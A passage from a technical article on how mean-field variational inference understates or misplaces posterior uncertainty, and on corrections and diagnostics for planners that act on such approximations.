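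Margossian and Saul also show that this gap equals the KL divergence that the fit minimises. Under equal correlations, the gap per unknown goes to zero as n grows, even though every variance stays too small by the factor 1 − ε. A low divergence, or an ELBO close to the log evidence, therefore does little to assure a planner that the fit is safe to use. The divergence averages over all directions, and nine of the ten in the example are almost right, but the planner bets entirely on the remaining one.

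They also tried the method on posteriors that are not Gaussian and compared the results with long MCMC runs. The models included a map of disease rates in Finland with 102 unknowns and a genetic model with 305. The fit sometimes overstated the variance of an individual unknown, but in every model it understated the variances on average.

### Can another divergence repair it?

Minimizing forward KL over the same diagonal family reproduces the variance of each unknown exactly. In the two-bet example, the planner would then use a variance of 1 in every direction. It would score 0.1 instead of −42.1 on the common bet, and 1.9 instead of 7.8 on the hedge. These results are safer, but the protection weakens with more unknowns. On the ten bets, the planner would score −35.5, so even with correct variances it would do worse than if it had not bet.

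No diagonal S can solve this, because the planner needs the correlations. Under any such S, the portfolios (1,1) and (1,−1) have the same variance, S₁₁ + S₂₂, while their exact variances are 3.8 and 0.2. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves more generally that, for Gaussians, a factorised approximation that gets each variance right must overestimate the entropy, and one that gets the entropy right must underestimate at least one variance, whichever divergence produced it.

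### When means and correlations survive

So far the mean has been exact because the posterior was Gaussian. Margossian and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, replace that assumption with symmetry. Suppose the posterior density p is the same at μ + z as at μ − z for every z, and its logarithm is concave, which rules out separate peaks. Suppose also that q belongs to a symmetric family that can shift its centre, such as the Gaussians. Then the reverse KL is lowest when q is centred at μ. The slope of log p at any point is equal and opposite to the slope at its mirror image across μ, so the slopes cancel when averaged over a q centred at μ, and no small shift of q improves the fit. This holds even if q is mean-field and p is strongly correlated, so the risk-neutral planner is protected well beyond the Gaussian case.

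Real posteriors are only roughly symmetric, and their asymmetry depends on the amount of data. In a logistic regression, Margossian and Saul found that the variational mean matched the mean from a long MCMC run when there were no observations and the posterior was just the symmetric prior, and also when there were 128 observations. With four observations, it was visibly off. A planner that starts acting after a handful of observations is in the range where the variational mean was inaccurate.

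How the analyst parameterizes the model can matter as much as the data. One test case is a standard model of coaching effects in eight schools. In its usual form, the posterior is highly asymmetric, and the average error in the means was 0.68, relative to the larger of the posterior standard deviation and the size of the mean. A change of variables that leaves the model itself the same reduced the error to 0.004.

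Their second theorem concerns correlations and needs stronger assumptions. The posterior must have elliptical contours, all of the same shape, and q must have a full covariance matrix. The fitted S then equals cΣ for some constant c, so all the correlations are exact, but c can differ from 1. A planner that uses S chooses the right mix of bets, but at 1/c times the right size. It still gains something if c is above one half and loses if c is below.

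Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025), in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference*, extend both results to heavy-tailed posteriors and to a broad class of divergences that includes forward KL and the alpha-divergences. They warn that the constant may be arbitrarily small or large. When they fitted Gaussians to a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, every divergence gave the correct mean and correlation, but each gave a different variance. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) derives Margossian and Saul's guarantees from a more general theory of symmetry, assuming that the best fit is unique. That assumption fails when the posterior has two well-separated peaks, and q fits only one of them.

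### Richer families and corrected covariances

The obvious remedy is to allow correlations in q. A Gaussian family with a full covariance matrix contains the exact posterior of the two bets, so the fit would be perfect and the planner would stake 0.526 on each. A block mean-field family that kept the two bets in one block would give the same result. The first drawback of a full covariance matrix is that the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of unknowns.

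The second drawback is that the larger optimisation may go wrong. Giordano and colleagues tried the full-covariance option in Stan, a widely used statistics package, and on their examples it gave much worse posterior means than the mean-field option. That could leave a planner worse off, since an error in the means misleads even a risk-neutral one. They also cite Turner and Sahani, who noted that a more expressive family does not necessarily estimate means and variances better.

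Giordano and colleagues prefer to keep the mean-field fit and correct its covariance afterwards, using a method from statistical physics called linear response. The method uses the fact that if we multiply the posterior density by exp(t·θ), for a small vector t, and rescale it to integrate to one, the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to t, at t = 0, is exactly the posterior covariance. For example, a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and covariance Σ becomes a Gaussian with mean μ + Σt.

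For the two bets, tilting the posterior by t = (0.1, 0) moves the exact mean by (0.1, 0.09). The tilted posterior is still Gaussian, so the mean-field fit q matches its mean exactly and shifts by the same amount. Dividing this shift by 0.1 gives a variance of 1 for the first bet and a covariance of 0.9 between the two, which recovers the correlation that q cannot represent.

Nobody has to refit the model to find this response. If η stands for the parameters of q, H for the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to η at the optimum, and g for the derivatives of the means of q with respect to η, the corrected covariance is

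g H⁻¹ g′

In the Gaussian case, the formula for the divergence shows that the part of H corresponding to the means is Σ⁻¹, whose inverse is Σ.

The correction takes a moderate amount of computing. On four models from Stan's example library, the corrected standard deviations were consistently close to those from MCMC, and the whole procedure ran about five times faster. In a larger test, on 61,895 clicks on online advertisements from 5,000 advertisers, the mean-field fit took 57 seconds. Adding the corrections for the five regression coefficients brought the total to 104 seconds, and including every advertiser's effect brought it to 553. MCMC took nearly six hours. However, the advertising model suits the method because most entries of H are zero. Giordano and colleagues say that the advantage diminishes for models with thousands of parameters and no such structure. A planner with a short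 list of candidate actions can avoid forming H by solving one linear system per action for the variance of that action's payoff.

The correction has two requirements that a planner could easily violate. One is that the optimization must reach a true optimum. Giordano and colleagues found that commonly used stochastic gradient methods stop too far from it for the corrected covariance to be reliable, and that it may even contain negative variances. They recommend second-order Newton methods, which in their experience also reached a good optimum faster than first-order ones.

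The correction also requires the mean-field means to be accurate and to stay accurate under the tilt. In one of the four Stan models, an ecological study of animal survival, some means were inaccurate, which made some of the corrected standard deviations wrong. *Fast Variational Bayes for Large Spatial Data* (2025) rules out the correction for the noise variance and spatial covariance parameters of its models because their mean-field estimates are typically biased.

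For large samples, Han and Yang instead propose refitting the variational approximation many times with random weights on the observations and using the distribution of the fitted means as the posterior. The fits can run in parallel, but each draw from the posterior requires a complete optimisation.

Comparing the corrected covariance with the original is a useful check even when the corrected one is somewhat inaccurate. Giordano and colleagues point out that the two agree when q has the right means and variances, so a discrepancy indicates a fault in q. A planner can make this comparison just for the action it is about to take. For the common bet, it would find a corrected variance of 1.9, compared with 0.19 under q.

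## Linear regression beyond the training data

In the two-bet example, the mean-field posterior overstated the risk of one portfolio and understated the risk of another, and these errors depended on an assumed correlation. In a regression, the training data determines the correlations, so mean-field inference tends to be too cautious near the data and overconfident away from it. Analysts usually check a model on inputs that resemble the training data, but a planner can choose inputs that don't.

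Odgers and colleagues prove this for Bayesian linear regression. An output y depends on P inputs x through P unknown coefficients θ:

y = θ·x + ε

The noise ε is normal with known variance σ², and the prior makes the coefficients independent normals with mean zero and variance 1/α. If the N training inputs, centred on zero, form the rows of a matrix X, the exact posterior is Gaussian with covariance

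Σ = ( X′X/σ² + αI )⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets is a precision, the inverse of a variance. The prior supplies a precision of α in every direction, and the data add to it only in directions along which the training inputs vary. An off-data direction therefore keeps nearly all of its prior variance. The predictive variance at an input x is x′Σx under the exact posterior and x′Sx under the mean-field one. The two posteriors have the same mean, so their predictions differ only in variance.

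### Arithmetic and harmonic means

The eigenvectors v₁, …, v_P of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the posterior errors are uncorrelated. Let δ_q be the exact variance along v_q, and let w_pq be the square of the p-th component of v_q. For each coefficient p, these weights total one. The exact variance of the coefficient is the weighted arithmetic mean of the δ's. By the mean-field formula from the two bets, its variance under q is the weighted harmonic mean, with the same weights:

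S_pp = 1 / Σ_q ( w_pq / δ_q )

A harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean and lies closer to the smallest values, which explains the overconfidence about individual coefficients. But it can't fall below the smallest δ, so mean-field inference either matches or overstates the variance in the direction where the exact variance is smallest. With this prior, the training inputs vary most along that direction.

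Odgers and colleagues also find that the two errors balance. Divide the mean-field variance along each eigenvector by the exact variance, and the P ratios average exactly one. For the two bets they were 0.1 and 1.9. Odgers and colleagues offer no intuition for this, but rescaling S provides one. Multiplying S by a constant c changes the part of the KL divergence that depends on c to

½ [ c · tr(Σ⁻¹S) − P log c ]

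which is lowest at c = P / tr(Σ⁻¹S). The fitted S is already the best diagonal matrix, so c must be 1 and the trace must equal P. The trace is also the sum of the P ratios. It follows that mean-field inference can overstate the variance along an eigenvector by at most a factor of P, while the factor by which it can understate one has no limit.

Their main theorem concerns the average predictive variance over the training inputs. Because X′X equals σ²(Σ⁻¹ − αI), this average is

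(σ²/N) (P − α tr Σ) under the exact posterior, and

(σ²/N) (P − α tr S) under the mean-field posterior.

Because q never overstates the variance of any coefficient, the trace of S never exceeds the trace of Σ. On inputs like the training data, the average predictive variance under q is therefore at least as large as under the exact posterior, so q's overconfidence about the coefficients makes it underconfident in its predictions there. If test inputs instead pointed in every direction equally often, the average predictive variance would be proportional to the trace, and q would be overconfident on average.

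### Ten parameters and a held-out test

Take a regression with ten coefficients, each with a prior variance of 1. In this invented example, the data reduce the variance to 0.01 in nine perpendicular directions. They contain nothing about the tenth, in which all ten inputs change by the same amount, so its variance is still 1. Each coefficient has a weight of 0.1 on the tenth direction and 0.9 on the other nine together, which gives

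S_pp = 1 / (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1) = 1 / 90.1 ≈ 0.0111

All ten mean-field variances are equal, so the predictive variance under q is 0.0111 for every input of length one. This is 11% too high in the nine directions that the data cover and too low by a factor of 90 in the tenth.

Suppose the analyst checks the model on a random tenth of the data, held out from training. Those inputs all lie in the nine covered directions, so the test can show at most that q's predictive variance is 11% too large. Even that would be hard to detect, because the observed errors also include noise. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, a typical input has a predictive variance of about 0.089 under the exact posterior and 0.099 under the mean-field one, so the analyst would have to distinguish total variances of 1.089 and 1.099.

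Suppose a planner uses the model to choose between two actions, each an input of length one. Action A lies in a covered direction and has an expected payoff of 0.5. Action B lies in the tenth direction and has an expected payoff of 0.7. The posterior mean in a direction without data is the prior mean of zero, so B's payoff doesn't come from the regression. Assume it is a known saving in cost, such as a farmer makes by switching to a cheaper fertiliser.

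If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each expected payoff, A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.3 under the exact posterior. Under q, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.59, so the planner chooses B. The true chance that B loses money is 24%, but under q it is below one in ten billion.

The held-out test doesn't detect this because it averages over inputs from past practice, while the planner chooses its own input. If past inputs were kept to one region out of habit, inputs outside it may well have better expected payoffs, and q is overconfident there.

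### Cold and warm posteriors

Analysts who find q too cautious on held-out data often use a cold posterior, which raises the whole posterior density, prior and likelihood together, to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1. In this regression model, cooling leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the covariance by T, so the mean-field fit has covariance TS. A warm posterior has T above 1.

Cold posteriors often improve the predictions of Bayesian neural networks. Other researchers have attributed the improvement to data augmentation or to a wrong prior or likelihood. Odgers and colleagues accept these causes and add one that operates even when the model is correct. Mean-field predictions are too uncertain near the data, and cooling corrects this.

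A single temperature can't correct q's variance in every direction. In the ten-parameter example, a temperature of 0.901 gives exactly the right variance of 0.01 in the nine covered directions. It also lowers the variance in the tenth to 0.01, so q understates that variance 100-fold instead of 90-fold. Correcting the tenth direction would take a temperature of about 90, and q would then overstate the variance in the other nine 100-fold. An analyst who tunes the temperature on held-out data will always choose a temperature below 1.

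Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in real data from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Their regressions used 500 bump-shaped functions of the inputs and still had a closed-form exact posterior. To get off-data test points, they sorted each data set by one input and split it. They searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance. For training points and ordinary test points, the best temperature was below 1 on every data set and every measure. Off-data points always needed a higher temperature than ordinary test points, and often one above 1.

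Many practitioners temper only the likelihood, not the prior. This also shifts the posterior mean, so it can introduce an error that misleads even a risk-neutral planner.

Some evidence suggests that cold posteriors help agents. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested a Bayesian form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions by trial and error, on the simplified video games of the MinAtar suite. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds, lower temperatures were clearly associated with better performance. But an agent in a game observes the result of each action it tries, so any region it visits soon enters its training data, and a mistake only loses points. The result is therefore little evidence about a planner that must commit to an untried action and gets only one attempt.

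### Many parameters and one informed direction

The off-data error almost disappears in another case that Odgers and colleagues study. Every training input is a multiple of (1, …, 1), so the data reduce the variance only in that direction, and the other P − 1 directions keep their prior variance. The farm that always spread equal amounts of two fertilisers is an example with two parameters. The table shows the results of the harmonic-mean formula for a prior variance of 1 and an exact variance of 0.01 along (1, …, 1).

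| Parameters | Mean-field variance | Overstatement on the data | Understatement off the data | Best temperature on the data | Best temperature off the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0198 | 1.98-fold | 50-fold | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 0.912 | 91-fold | 1.10-fold | 0.011 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 parameters, the mean-field posterior barely differs from the prior. A cautious planner using it would reject actions that the data show to be safe, but would judge the risk of untried actions about correctly.

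The experiments of Odgers and colleagues, averaged over 10,000 repetitions, follow this pattern. On the data, cooling improved both models' predictions, and the best temperature was much lower for the model with 1,024 parameters than for the one with two. Off the data, the two-parameter model predicted best when warmed, and the larger model predicted best at a temperature of about 1. Cooling the larger model too much harmed its predictions on the data less than cooling it too little. Without cooling, its predictions on the data were far worse than those of a point estimate, which has no parameter uncertainty.

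An analyst therefore has a strong reason to cool the larger model, but cooling brings back the overconfidence. At a temperature of 0.011, the variance is 0.01 in every direction, which is correct on the data but 100 times too low away from it, as in the cooled ten-parameter model.

What separates the two cases is the amount of information the data supply per parameter, compared with the prior. When all the mean-field variances are equal, q understates the variance in a direction without data by a factor of

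1 + (data precision per parameter) / (prior precision)

In the ten-parameter example, the data add a precision of 99 in each of nine directions, an average of 89.1 per parameter, so the factor is 90.1. In the large model, the data add a precision of 99 in only one direction, an average of about 0.097 across 1,024 parameters, so the factor is 1.10.

A large number of parameters therefore does not by itself prevent overconfidence. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance returns to the prior variance as P grows, but they hold the exact variance in the informed direction fixed. That is reasonable if the input vectors keep the same length as P grows. Many analysts instead scale each input to have a variance of 1. The data precision per parameter is then N/σ², whatever the value of P. With 100 observations and noise and prior variances of 1, q understates off-data variance by a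 factor of 101. This factor shrinks with P only if the analyst also narrows the prior on each coefficient.

Odgers and colleagues looked for the same widening in curve fitting. With 16 bump functions, the mean-field prediction of a smooth curve matched the exact one well. With 1,024, it was far too uncertain near the data, although the exact prediction had hardly changed. They also trained two small two-layer neural networks on a sine wave, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger one had much wider intervals. They call this evidence preliminary. It compares two approximate fits with each other, not with an exact posterior.

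### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Neural networks have no closed-form posterior, so researchers compare mean-field fits with either Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses gradients, or a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior does have a closed form. A suitably scaled Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on two separate clusters of points from a sine wave. HMC gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wider ones in the gap, while the mean-field error bars were about as narrow in the gap as at the clusters. The curve can vary in the gap and still fit both clusters only if a change in one weight is offset by changes in others. Mean-field weights vary independently, so any variation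 large enough to widen the error bars in the gap also spoils the fit at the clusters.

The usual benchmark for such networks takes its test points at random from the whole data set. Foong and colleagues instead sorted each data set by one input at a time and removed the middle third as the test set. The mean-field networks were among the best methods on the usual test, but on the middle thirds of two data sets, energy and naval, they failed about as badly as ordinary networks with no uncertainty about their weights. The log-likelihood of the ordinary networks was dozens or hundreds of units below that of the linearised Laplace approximation, an older method that fits a Gaussian with full covariance at a peak of the posterior and treats the network as linear in its weights nearby. The Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on the usual test and did not fail badly on the middle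 thirds. For a planner, removing the middle or the edge of a data set is a more relevant check than removing random points, although it only tests directions in which some data exist.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that no mean-field approximation can remedy the shallow case. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, then the predictive variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If q is confident at both inputs, it must therefore be confident there too, whatever the prior, divergence or optimiser.

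Most of the proof rests on one formula. With the first-layer weights held fixed, the variance of the output is

Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ)² + Var(b)

where wᵢ are the output weights, ψ(aᵢ) the outputs of the hidden units and b a constant offset. Every term is a convex function of the input, so the sum can't rise between two points where it is low. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could cancel the variance at the clusters and leave it high in the gap.

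They then gave the networks a task in which missing uncertainty affects decisions. In active learning, the model chooses which data point to label next, and here it picked the one with the highest predictive variance. Each model started with five points from the 14-input naval data set and chose 50 more. The table shows the test error after these choices and after 50 random ones, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

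| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Mean-field, chosen | Mean-field, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Choosing points by exact uncertainty reduced the error about threefold. Choosing them by mean-field uncertainty made the one-layer network almost useless, because this method picked no points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data. With four layers, choosing by mean-field uncertainty did about as well as random choice.

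### The case for depth

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that the mean-field assumption does little harm in deep networks, because multiplying layers together creates the correlations that a single layer lacks. In a network with no nonlinear units, the weight matrices multiply into one matrix. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with at least three layers of independent weights, any two entries of this product can be correlated. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough width can match any posterior distribution of its predictions.

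Their experiments compare diagonal covariances with full or structured ones. In networks with about 1,000 parameters, they sampled the weights by HMC and fitted both a diagonal and a full Gaussian to one peak of the posterior. Restricting the Gaussian to a diagonal covariance made the fit much worse in shallow networks but barely worse in deep ones. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, published diagonal and structured methods had similar accuracy.

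The theorem shows that a good mean-field posterior exists, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that variational inference may not find it. Foong and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the mean and variance of the predictions, and show that the standard fit can fail to find such a posterior. Between two clusters of data, their mean-field networks often understated the standard deviation by about a factor of ten, and extra layers did not help. When they started the optimiser from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. In these deep networks, the problem comes at least partly from the objective and not only from the mean-field family.

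The ImageNet comparison is also weak evidence for a planner, because it uses ordinary test images and the ten-parameter model would pass that kind of validation too. Even on those images, the diagonal restriction worsened calibration for at least one network. Its accuracy was 78.6% with either covariance, but its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.046 with the diagonal covariance and 0.020 with the structured one.

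Later results give some support to using deeper networks. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) fitted an oscillating curve with networks of one to six layers. The accuracy and coverage of mean-field ReLU networks generally improved with depth. Outside the range of the training inputs, the deeper ones were nearly as accurate as HMC and had better uncertainty estimates. However, HMC was a poor reference in this experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that the deeper networks matched the exact posterior. In wide networks, HMC's intervals outside the training range contained almost none of the true curve, and Sheinkman and Wade suspect that the sampler generally failed to explore the posterior properly.

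### Wide networks that ignore the data

In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that as the width M of a network with an odd activation function grows, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior. An activation function is odd if reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, as with tanh.

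In a network with one hidden layer of width M, the predictive mean can differ from the prior mean by at most a constant times KL(q‖prior)/√M, because the network divides its final sum by √M. The mean-field family includes the prior, so the best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Its KL divergence from the prior therefore can't exceed its gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior, and that gain has a limit that doesn't depend on M. The difference between the means must then shrink to zero as M grows.

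In Coker and colleagues' experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the predictive mean of networks wider than 1,000 units stayed within about 0.01 of the prior mean. The theoretical bounds are too loose to cover the widths people normally use, but Sheinkman and Wade found that networks of 1,000 and 2,000 sigmoid units also reverted to the prior with 500 observations, while ReLU networks did not. Coker and colleagues construct a data set on which wide ReLU networks also avoid this collapse, though on the other data sets they tried, the fit of ReLU networks still worsened with width.

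For a planner, a collapsed network resembles the regression with 1,024 parameters, since its uncertainty off the data stays close to the prior. But the regression still had the exact mean, and the collapsed network loses that too. Even if the data show that an action is harmful, the planner returns to its prior estimate of the action. Wide error bars therefore don't make a collapsed network safe, and it can mislead even a risk-neutral planner.

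Tempering the likelihood can restore either the mean or the variance, but not both. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, analyse wide networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, at temperatures of τ/M^c for constants τ and c. As c increases, the predictive mean stays at its prior value until c = 1/2, where a suitable τ makes it equal the exact posterior mean. The variance stays at its prior value until c = 1, where a suitable τ makes it exact, but by then the mean has become the ordinary least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. No temperature of this form gets both right, even though the paper assumes that the inputs vary equally in every direction, which rules out off-data directions.

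With 10 inputs, 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, the formulas give an exact posterior mean that is two-thirds of the least-squares prediction. A planner that tempers until the variance is right would therefore overestimate every gain by half. Its penalty for uncertainty would be correct, but it would still accept too much risk because of the inflated gains.

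## A rare disaster that the approximation leaves out

A risk-neutral planner with linear payoffs loses the protection of an exact mean when the posterior has separate peaks and q covers only one of them. Take an action that pays 1 if θ lies in a peak with posterior probability 0.9, and −20 if θ lies in a distant second peak with probability 0.1. Its exact expected payoff is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

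If q covers only the larger peak, the action's expected payoff under q is +1. A planner that can do nothing and receive zero should do that, but even a risk-neutral planner using this q takes the action.

A planner that searches for the action with the highest expected payoff also tends to choose actions of this kind. An insurer that sells flood cover, for example, accepts a small chance of a large loss in return for steady premiums. If q leaves out the flood, the expected payoff includes the premiums but not the claims. Given 99 safe actions with a payoff of 0.5 and one dangerous action like the example, a planner using q picks the dangerous one every time, whereas a planner choosing at random would pick it one time in a hundred.

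### What it costs to drop a peak

Let the dropped peak have probability ε, and let q match the shape of the exact posterior everywhere else. Because q must total one, it equals p/(1 − ε) wherever it is positive. The log ratio of q to p is then the same at every point that q covers, and

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) log [ 1 / (1 − ε) ] dθ = −log(1 − ε)

The penalty for the omission is about 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when ε is 0.1 and 0.001 nats when ε is 0.001.

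This formula doesn't include the payoff. A loss of 2,000 with probability 0.001 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.1 each lower the expected payoff by 2, but the penalty for leaving the first out of q is about a hundredth of the penalty for leaving out the second.

No single Gaussian has a lower variational loss than one that leaves out the disaster. In the table, the peaks lie at θ = 0 and θ = 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the disaster happens if θ exceeds 5.

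| Gaussian q | KL(q‖p) in nats | Chance of disaster under q | Expected payoff under q |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the larger peak | 0.105 | almost 0 | 1 |
| On the smaller peak | 2.30 | almost 1 | −20 |
| Across both, with the mean and variance of p | 2.6 | 10% | −1.2 |

The reverse KL divergence is about 25 times larger for the wide Gaussian than for the one that leaves out the disaster. An optimiser that starts near the smaller peak may also settle there, and the planner then refuses the action because it treats the loss as certain.

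The wide Gaussian, which minimises forward KL, gets the expected payoff nearly right, partly by luck. If the disaster began at θ = 8, its exact probability would still be 9.8%, but the wide Gaussian would give it a probability of 1.3%, and the planner would again take the action. Larger values of α can also keep a small peak in q, and researchers have tried them in control problems.

### A limit for bounded payoffs

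If payoffs are bounded, a small divergence limits the error in the expected payoff. The total variation distance between p and q, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When the best and worst payoffs differ by B, the error is at most B × TV. In the example, TV is 0.1 and B is 21, so the error is at most 2.1, which is exactly the difference between the expected payoffs of +1 and −1.1.

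Pinsker's inequality connects this distance to the divergence:

TV ≤ √( KL(q‖p) / 2 )

For the example, the bound gives a total variation distance of at most 0.23 and an error of at most 4.8. A planner that compares several actions can lose at most twice the largest error, by the same argument about e(a) used for the optimizer's curse.

This bound gives weak protection against very large losses because it is proportional to B. Guaranteeing an error below 1 when payoffs range from 1 to −2,000 would require a divergence below 2/2,001², or about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Actual fits have much larger divergences. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, note that the divergence of a variational fit can easily lie anywhere between 1 and nearly 500 nats. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality adds no information, since TV can't exceed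 1 anyway.

A sharper limit applies when q gives a disaster no probability. The disaster's probability under the exact posterior is then at most 1 − exp(−KL), and the two-peak example reaches this limit. But even when q is within 0.01 nats of the exact posterior, the disaster can still have a probability of about 1%, however large the loss.

With unbounded payoffs, there may be no limit. Huggins and colleagues construct posteriors with a single peak and a heavy tail for which the divergence stays below 0.12 nats while the exact variance exceeds q's variance by an arbitrarily large factor. In another of their constructions, the divergence stays below 0.3 nats while the mean of q is wrong by arbitrarily many of q's standard deviations. The disaster can therefore lie in a heavy tail as well as in a separate peak.

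### Checks and their blind spots

An analyst can't tell from the ELBO that 0.105 nats are missing, because log p(data) is unknown. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues add in *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) that the ELBO has no interpretable scale and that reparameterizing the model shifts it, so no value shows that a fit is good enough. Held-out predictions can mislead too. In their logistic regressions, stronger correlations between the inputs made the mean-field fit worse, but the test score improved because the outcomes became easier to predict.

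They propose a diagnostic called k̂ ("k-hat"), which works in three steps:

1. Draw many values θₛ from q.
2. For each one, compute the importance ratio p(θₛ, data) / q(θₛ). If q were exact, all the ratios would be equal.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios (about 95 out of 1,000) and report its shape parameter k̂. A larger k̂ means a heavier tail, with a few draws dominating the rest.

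The technique comes from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which also smooths the largest ratios and uses the ratios as weights to correct averages taken under q. Yao and colleagues consider a fit close if k̂ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7.

The diagnostic catches many bad fits. On the eight-schools model, k̂ was 1.00 in the usual form and 0.64 after the change of variables mentioned earlier. In a linear regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ rose from 0.61 to 4.4 when the optimiser stopped at its default tolerance instead of a stricter one. On a leukaemia data set with 7,129 features and 72 observations, the fit missed one of two peaks, which distorted the joint distribution enough to produce a k̂ of 9.8. Yao and colleagues expect that, in practice, a missed peak will usually distort the joint distribution enough for k̂ to be high.

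If the peaks are well separated, however, k̂ does not detect the problem. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its mass in one peak and 20% in another. A Gaussian fitted to either peak has constant importance ratios, so k is zero, which is a perfect result. Likewise, with the risky action, every draw from q has a ratio of 0.9 × p(data), so all the weights are equal and the corrected expected payoff is still +1. With the peaks at 0 and 10, only about one draw in eleven million from q falls where the second peak contributes more to the posterior than the first.

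*Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, did not find the diagnostic effective for judging the fit, at least for point estimates of distance. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) builds q from several components, so it can add peaks, but it still uses the diagnostic's 0.7 threshold to find which unknowns already have a good enough fit. It takes the draws for this test from the component with the largest weight, so the test could miss a peak far from that component.

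Huggins and colleagues object that a low k̂ shows only that q is a good source of draws for reweighting. In a regression with two correlated coefficients, one mean-field fit had a k̂ of 0.34 even though its covariance was badly wrong. They instead bound the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn q into p. In the example, a tenth of the mass must move 10 units, so the distance is 1. Unlike KL, this distance grows as the missing peak moves further away. Bounding it also bounds the error in the mean, and bounding a slightly stricter version bounds the error in the standard deviation.

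To compute the bound, they combine the ELBO with an upper bound on log p(data), called the CUBO:

CUBO = ½ log E_q[ ( p(θ, data) / q(θ) )² ]

The gap between the two bounds limits how far q can be from p, and this limit and the spread of q together give a limit on the Wasserstein distance. For the eight-schools model, the limit on the Wasserstein distance was 983 in the usual form and 15 after the change of variables. The limit of 15 is very loose, since the actual error in the means was 0.14, but the method ranked the two fits correctly.

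The theorem behind the bound is sound, but the analyst has to estimate the CUBO from draws of q. In the example with peaks at 0 and 10, the true CUBO is almost 48 nats above log p(data), because draws near the second peak would have enormous ratios. A sample of a million draws will almost certainly contain none of them. The estimated CUBO and ELBO then both equal log(0.9 × p(data)), so the estimated gap is zero, as it would be if q fit the posterior perfectly.

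A check that uses only draws from q cannot find a peak where none of those draws land. Yao and colleagues suggest running the optimiser from many widely scattered starting points, which can find such a peak. They also suggest estimating forward KL by reweighting draws from q, but with peaks this far apart that estimate also misses the peak.

Their second diagnostic instead draws a true θ from the prior, simulates data from it, fits q to those data and records where θ falls within q. Over many repetitions, a lopsided pattern in these positions reveals a bias. This can expose a missing peak unless the prior is too narrow, but it measures the method's average performance, not its fit to the actual data. If the disaster has a prior probability of 0.001, a thousand simulations will include it once on average.

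A planner can also search for the disaster directly. It can compute p(θ, data) for any θ, so before acting it can look for the most probable θ at which the action would do serious harm. In the example, this search finds the peak at 10, where the density is one ninth of that at the larger peak. The search requires the payoffs as well as the posterior.

### Fitting q to the decision

Loss-calibrated inference takes the payoffs of each action into account when fitting the approximate posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues introduce it with the example of a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. Shutting the plant down incurs a moderate loss, and running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature. The Gaussian that minimises reverse KL misses the small peak. The one that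 minimises forward KL still underestimates the chance of a meltdown, so the operator wrongly keeps the plant running. A third Gaussian fits the posterior less well in general but leads the operator to shut the plant down.

Ideally, q would minimise the expected loss of the action it leads to, but calculating that loss requires the exact posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues use a bound instead. If every payoff u(a, θ) is positive, then for any q

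log E_p[ u(a, θ) ] ≥ E_q[ log u(a, θ) ] − KL(q‖p)

The new term favours a q that puts its mass where the action pays well. The two sides differ by the reverse KL from q to a utility-weighted posterior,

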